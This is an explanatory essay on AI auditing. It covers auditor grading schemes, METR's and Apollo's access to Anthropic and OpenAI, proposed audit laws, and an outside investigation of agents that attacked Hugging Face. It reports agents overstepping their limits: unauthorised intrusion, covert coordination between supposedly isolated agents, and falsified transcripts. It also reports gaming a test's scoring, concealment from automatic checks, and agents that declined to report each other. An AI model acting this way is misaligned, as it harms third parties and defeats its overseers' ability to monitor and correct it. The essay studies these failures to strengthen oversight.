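The argument for using the lowest grade is that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved clean report. An auditor under the company's control might sign any report, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss the same faults the agent does, and a falsified log can support any account of what happened.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades. For each combination, they calculated the audit's chance of detecting the fault it was worst at finding, then compared that chance with the scores that different rules would give.

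| Rule | Gave too much credit | Gave too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 27% of combinations | 23% |
| Average of the grades | 92% | 5% |
| Product of the grades | 16% | 34% |

Averaging the grades does badly because a good grade for control can hide a worthless log. But the results don't show that using the lowest grade is best, since multiplying the grades gives too much credit less often than using the lowest does. The test also favours strict rules by design, because the model multiplies the chances of catching and reporting a fault and sets the result to zero if the evidence is inadequate, so failing at any one of these makes the whole result zero.

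Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can also rank audits in the wrong order, because a 2 for control doesn't give the same amount of protection as a 2 for shared components. An internal team with grade 3 for both shared components and evidence gets an overall grade of 1 because it reports to the company's management. In the model, it has at least a 52% chance of finding and reporting each kind of fault. The outside firm in the email example has an overall grade of 2 but only a 46% chance of finding and reporting some faults. The authority's auditor also has an overall grade of 1, yet it would never detect a rewritten log.

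For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want every audit report to include all three grades. Separate grades would also help a company decide what to buy. If the company hired an outside firm that used the same model as the email agent, the firm would find and report only about 9% of some faults in the model, even with well-protected records. Giving the company's internal team a different model and better records would help far more.

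### Twenty-seven programs

The calculations assume that reviewers who share no components miss faults independently. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions produce. This method should be extremely reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student's program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

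Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had been told not to discuss the task, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

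An email that hints at a customer's illness without naming it could be a hard case of this kind. The email agent, another vendor's model and a human reviewer might all miss the hint, although they share no components. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this limit. Changing the auditor's model can remove only the correlation that the shared model caused, so even an auditor with grade 3 for shared components may miss what the agent missed.

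Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, but their figures show a large benefit from extra versions. The average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, while a randomly chosen pair failed together in about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as expected if the programs failed independently. The method is attracting interest again because AI has made extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

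Hard cases also make it difficult to know how many auditors are enough. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is 0.44. If about 4.6% of faults are too hard for any auditor to catch, nine auditors together still miss 4.6%. If faults instead range gradually from easy to hard, nine auditors together miss only 0.9%. Two auditors together would miss 4.9% in either case, so an experiment would need at least three auditors to tell which is true.

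A company can plant faults to measure how strongly its auditor's misses correlate with its agent's. Suppose it plants private details in 200 test emails, and the agent and the auditor each miss the details in 40. If their misses are unrelated, about 8 emails should be missed by both. If 24 are missed by both, the correlation is 0.5, and the auditor has caught only 16 of the 40 that the agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a larger study of this kind, with auditors at every level of overlap with the agent's components, to replace the percentages they had to assume.

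## Third-party audits of AI companies

Auditors can plant private details to find out what an email agent misses in a test, but this doesn't show whether the agent behaves the same way outside tests. That may depend on how the developer trained the model. If the training rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, the agent could pass every test and still hide violations in real use. The developer holds the training records that might reveal this, so auditors may need to examine the company as well as the agent.

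*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits for developers of "frontier" systems, defined as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information, check the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper warns against judging a whole company by one component tested in isolation. A model can do well in tests even if its developer's security is too weak to stop someone from stealing it. It can also cause harm without being sold, because developers use agents internally.

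Outsiders can't see which safeguards a developer applies in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. The models were running without the released versions' safeguards, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Nobody could have discovered either fact by testing the released product.

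Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which Anthropic identified in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Preparing for an outside assessor had exposed a gap in the company's own search. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other incident as severe. But this wider search relied on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

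### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Access and duration | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time, with some non-public information | Depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
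| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of the company's risks | Depends less on the company's statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider still, covering the company's systems and decision-making | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

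A developer might claim that it never rewarded its model for hiding failures. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and read the documents the developer supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read training records and interview the staff who wrote them. Either audit could reach the wrong conclusion if the developer left some training runs out of the records. To rule this out, an AAL-4 auditor would need to know that the records are complete.

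Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might see a model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions. To protect secrets, the company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly.

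Updates can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the researchers want every conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. A company that bought an email agent because of an audit would then know that the audit no longer applied once the vendor replaced the model.

The proposal's safeguards for independence include disclosing financial relationships, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. Its listed authors include three people from METR and two from Apollo Research, organisations that do this kind of work and so have an interest in the proposal. Being listed does not mean that an author endorses every claim.

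### What METR could see and publish

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of access can vary, even between one assessor and one company.

| Work | What METR could see | What the companies could block |
|---|---|---|
| Risks at four companies, published in May | Their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought; non-public information on capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress | Non-public information about themselves, but not the report |
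| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams use them | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | About fifteen interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Any non-public information |

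METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against countermeasures. It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months.

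Any of the companies could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell how many started. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, and if a fifth company had done so, the published report could look the same. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report may omit other information without saying so.

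METR disclosed these terms itself and wrote that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. It also admitted that needing good relationships with the companies had influenced some of its decisions. It seldom pushed back on redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but the absence of criticism of a particular company does not necessarily mean that METR had none.

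In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating it completely.

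METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led METR to disagree. This finding is useful because a company that relies on a faulty survey may reach a wrong conclusion next time, even if it was right this time. METR published its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

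The terms were weaker for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review for METR published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could criticise its reasoning but had no independent way to find facts it omitted. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering any conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for its restraint, but when a company has a veto, published reviews are a poor guide to how it treats criticism, because the public might never see the ones it blocked.

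### Employee-like access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, announced a much closer arrangement with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before the announcement and worked without the new access.

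*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

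This arrangement seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in the access it gives. An assessor who sits among the staff can ask follow-up questions and notice when a document contradicts what people say. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The work here is hard to repeat because a second team would need the same access.

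### The redacted assessment

METR had extensive access for its November assessment, but the public saw little of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined time equalled about two and a half people working full-time for the eleven weeks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate was based partly on an index that combines benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers'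 models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings relied on redacted evidence. Readers have a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but they can't examine the redacted evidence.

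Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because the best evidence about how a company has accelerated its research is also valuable to its competitors. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts could have helped most with this kind of evidence. An assurance level measures how much the auditor can know, so an assessment with excellent access can still tell everyone else little beyond its conclusion.

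The right to redact any non-public information was also broader than the one Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, which covered only preset categories. This may be because METR began the work two months before that announcement.

The private access revealed one important gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed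 readers better.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR and Anthropic had also agreed about the level of risk in May, so neither review shows what would happen if METR judged the risk to be high and Anthropic wanted to carry on.

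### Different terms at OpenAI

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will investigate whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether the models do this in demanding tests or have tried to in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

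Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to what staff say in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a training run rewarded concealment. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks and gossip, but it also gives the company influence over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

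METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The agreement limits the first phase to that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Transluce is the fourth assessor.

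Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI is instead giving its assessors selected material, such as particular saved versions of models and records from one training run. Assessors who see only selected material can test the claims they were hired to test, but are less likely to find problems that nobody thought to mention.

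### Whether METR is a meaningful check

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens for their models, which Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars.

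Gyges also traces METR's funding. A programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave METR $10 million. The programme's money had come from a funder called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but acknowledges having no proof.

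METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges believes few of METR's employees evaluate models. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens. For the November assessment, it took no payment and used the tokens mostly to analyse data. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It defends confidential assessments, arguing that publishing everything would help malicious users and expose commercial secrets. It also wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

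The record supports both sides. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had redacted the most informative material, which an assessor anxious to please the company would be unlikely to do. But METR's admission about its relationships supports Gyges's case more than the family and funding connections do, because the admission concerns what METR did. Anthropic's own standard also rules out evaluators that depend operationally on the company they evaluate. This rule is harder for METR to meet than the one on shares, because it can't assess internal models unless their developers give it access.

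Whether the objection about staff holds depends on the job. A few people can investigate one question in depth, as they did between August and October. They can't watch a company of thousands continuously, although they could examine samples and choose which incidents to pursue. The objection about authority still stands after Anthropic's October announcement because, although Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, METR has no legal right to stay in the building. METR's main protection is that dismissing it would probably damage Anthropic's reputation.

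Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. More staff and legal powers would not fix this, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

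An accountant can give a confidential opinion because readers know which rules the accounts had to follow. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, an opinion without the evidence is much less useful. Cotra's argument applies directly to METR's November estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3. It applies less to simpler claims that auditors could already check if they had access, such as whether a company has kept its promise to review every incident.

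### The White House accord and the state laws

In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so breaking the pledge may bring criticism but no penalty. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" also covers a wide range of arrangements. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible even though the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised.

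State laws will go further. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes four measures that lawmakers enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape some of them.

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year |
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors |
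| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

Illinois is the only one of the three states whose new law requires developers to be audited. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Because the duty falls on the developer, the developer will probably choose and pay its auditor, as companies do with their accountants. It could then replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one the following year. But it could not stop having audits altogether, whereas Anthropic could stop using METR.

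The audits support a law on catastrophic risks that requires developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. Someone whose private details were sent out in an email might learn from an audit whether the model's developer follows its framework, but probably nothing about the email. Annual audits may also be too infrequent. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in six months as they once did in a year, so between audits they could improve as much as they once did in two years.

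California's two laws complement the Illinois law by covering who may be an auditor and how auditors should work. They may also affect the collective scrutiny described earlier, depending on what counts as an "AI audit". A broad definition could require a university group to register before it tests recruitment agents for bias, while a narrow one might let a consultant avoid registration by calling the work an "assessment". Virginia legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

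Registration doesn't guarantee that someone checks an auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to help discipline auditors, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts. But the firm approved those accounts despite having a great deal of reputation to lose.

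## An outside investigation of 1,200 agents

Even with full cooperation, an auditor may be unable to work out what hundreds of agents did together. A hard case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was running security tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the intrusion into Hugging Face.

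Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side, but only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. OpenAI let three outsiders examine them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt was under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

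### Six days on site

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a two-day visit. OpenAI later invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts they had | Main progress |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 by the end | Interviewed staff and received a full copy of the messages, late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Put shared files back together, estimated when actions happened and began tracing messages to their authors |
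| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Worked out who wrote and read which messages, and in what order |

The copy of the messages had 1.2 million entries, mostly because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to over 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, which OpenAI normally keeps secret. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate their usage was worth about $400,000.

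The transcripts did not include the time of each action, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover all of the times with the staff time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid one known time and estimated it from the known times around it. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the tests covered only stretches with many known times, and estimates near the start or end of a run could be hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

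### Checking for missing transcripts

When the company under investigation selects the evidence, it may leave out agents that matter, even by accident. To test for this, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If no transcripts were missing, they would contain that action for every message.

The 285 transcripts available on the second visit failed this test. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for matches the search had missed, the transcripts were estimated to cover roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs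 of the intrusion, which missed most of what the agents did.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that returned transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93. They traced six more to an agent but not a particular action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's computing environment restarted. They couldn't find the author of the last message.

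From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. They traced 93 of the 100 sampled messages to an action, which is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. They traced 99 to an agent, which is compatible with a share as low as 95%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. Even so, 90% is high for a workflow that nobody had planned or intended to record as a whole.

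The test can't find messages that were never on this board or had disappeared from it. Agents also communicated elsewhere, although the investigators believe this was a small minority of their communication. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had enough control over its systems that they could have deleted messages fairly easily. The investigators saw no successful deletions, but couldn't rule them out. For the transcripts, they relied on OpenAI's statement that it had removed nothing, which is only grade 1 evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

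The larger dataset also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The two-day inquiry that OpenAI first agreed to would have missed this.

### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, three people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than thirty years to finish all 1,300. The investigators had six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

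These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They picked out the relevant passages, rated each from 1 to 5 for importance and explained what was happening. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a sample of the rest, and wrote summaries. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from their final dataset.

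The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended heavily on how the investigators defined a behaviour. Under strict criteria, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

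GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent described a malicious submission in harmless-sounding terms, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the submission. An investigator who read only the summaries would have viewed the agents too favourably.

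About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have shared blind spots with the agents it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues write that they also can't rule out that the model lied to them. They saw no sign of it, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats this dependence on AI as the main lesson of the inquiry.

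The AI readers' unreliability matters more for some tasks than for others. When an AI reader matches a message to the action that wrote it, a person can check the match in a minute by comparing the two texts. A missed match makes the dataset look less complete than it is, which is the safer error. An AI reader's explanation of why an agent joined the attack is much harder to check, because a person would have to read a long stretch of the transcript. The investigators' figures on completeness are therefore more trustworthy than their figures on motives.

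### What they found out

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What were the agents' instructions? | Security tasks that each had to be solved in one specified way |
| What happened, and in what order? | The main message board began on 8 July, the attack peaked on 11 July, and activity had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July |
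| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, but mainly from automatic checks and rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on large projects with coordinators who assigned work |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as specified |

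Hugging Face inferred that the agents were after the test's solutions, but this was only part of their motive. According to the transcripts, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how to get them past the scoring system. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the scoring system to be the main motive for only about 60%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

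The investigation gives little reason to expect that agents will report each other. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes it for having "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", so most of the direct evidence of what the agents were thinking comes from the outside investigators. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that only OpenAI's report covers the whole period, including the week when the company's monitoring failed to reveal that its own agents were responsible. The report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI's staff gave the agents.

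### METR's proposal for such inquiries

In late July, METR had published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. An investigation would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

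| | METR's proposal | The August inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | All models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Transcripts | Complete, or enough to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete for one week |
| Staff | Interviews | Interviews with nine researchers |
| Training | Searches of the training data and, ideally, experiments that leave some of it out | Out of scope |
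| Planned fixes | Assess whether they address the causes | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months, or less for a narrower first inquiry | Six days on site, four weeks from agreement to publication |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just led an attack, but it meant nobody could rerun the model with small changes to see what had caused its behavior, or find out whether it would have done something worse. A later investigation could still run these tests under tighter security, as long as OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy.

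Six of the seven questions closely match questions in METR's proposal. The inquiry left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether the test contributed. The evidence supports a "yes", though a developer might welcome that answer because outsiders had designed the test. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the specified way, and Forlini reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. An impossible task can explain why an agent looked for a way to cheat, but explaining why hundreds of them were willing to attack another company to do it would probably require the training data.

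OpenAI also chose the dates, and the investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or OpenAI's own investigation. Under Nian and colleagues' definition, an audit should also identify who was responsible. The investigators identified the agents that took part but couldn't examine the decisions by OpenAI's staff that had made the attack possible.

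### A precedent, or only a favour?

Wijk and colleagues write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They point out that OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, answered their questions openly and gave them more data when they asked.

Critics reply that an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the dates and questions and can edit the result. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred, and it withheld details of how it had trained the main model. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

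The redactions seem to have done little damage. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. Readers learned far more from this report than from METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which lost most of its best evidence. The investigators also published the embarrassing fact that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

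The critics have a better argument in one of the report's footnotes, where the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which criticisms they softened. Future investigators will face the same pressure as long as developers can decline to invite anyone.

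The limits on scope are more serious than the editing. A reader can allow for a cautious tone, but can't guess what the researchers would have found in the weeks they weren't allowed to examine. Their findings can fairly be called independent, because they reached their own conclusions about the questions they were given, but they didn't work on independent terms.

### Cost and consent

The $400,000 works out to about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. That is cheap for an incident of this size, but it leaves out the salaries of the investigators and of the OpenAI staff who collected the data. Most audits would cost far less. A run like the customer email might be a few thousand tokens long instead of several million, and an AI model could read it for a few cents.

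The investigators needed more than money from OpenAI. The analysis contained so much material about hacking that GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters interfered with it until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An investigator OpenAI didn't want there would have had neither change, and might have had to use a weaker model.

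OpenAI's consent also determined how complete the evidence was. On 3 August, the investigators offered OpenAI a choice between providing broader data and letting them publish sooner with a clear account of the gaps. OpenAI chose earlier publication because collecting the data would take too long. It changed its mind only after its own test confirmed how much was missing. If it had kept to its first decision, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

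Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose to remove this dependence by creating a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and for which airlines have to preserve wreckage and records. The new body would open an investigation only after clearly defined events, protect some confidential information by law and bring in outside experts such as METR. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that trade secrets don't make such access impossible, because outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property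 to protect.

Such a body could have chosen its own dates, demanded all the transcripts on the first day and examined why OpenAI's monitoring failed. Its staff would not have had to worry about being invited back. But legal powers would not have made the transcripts shorter or the AI readers more reliable, and they can't produce records that a company never kept. OpenAI's researchers might also have spoken less freely to a government investigator than to visitors their employer had invited, especially as several state attorneys general were already interested in the case.

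## Review by professionals who answer for the work

A federal investigator would take up only the most serious incidents. Much of the everyday checking falls to accountants, lawyers, engineers and doctors, who were signing for other people's work long before agents existed. Unlike the employee who clicks "approve" on the customer email, they had to prove their competence before they could practise, they put their name to the work, and they can lose their licence for doing it badly. They also owe duties to people other than the client, such as the investors who rely on a company's accounts or the court that reads a lawyer's brief. The employee may be just as careful, but no professional body enforces a duty to the customer.

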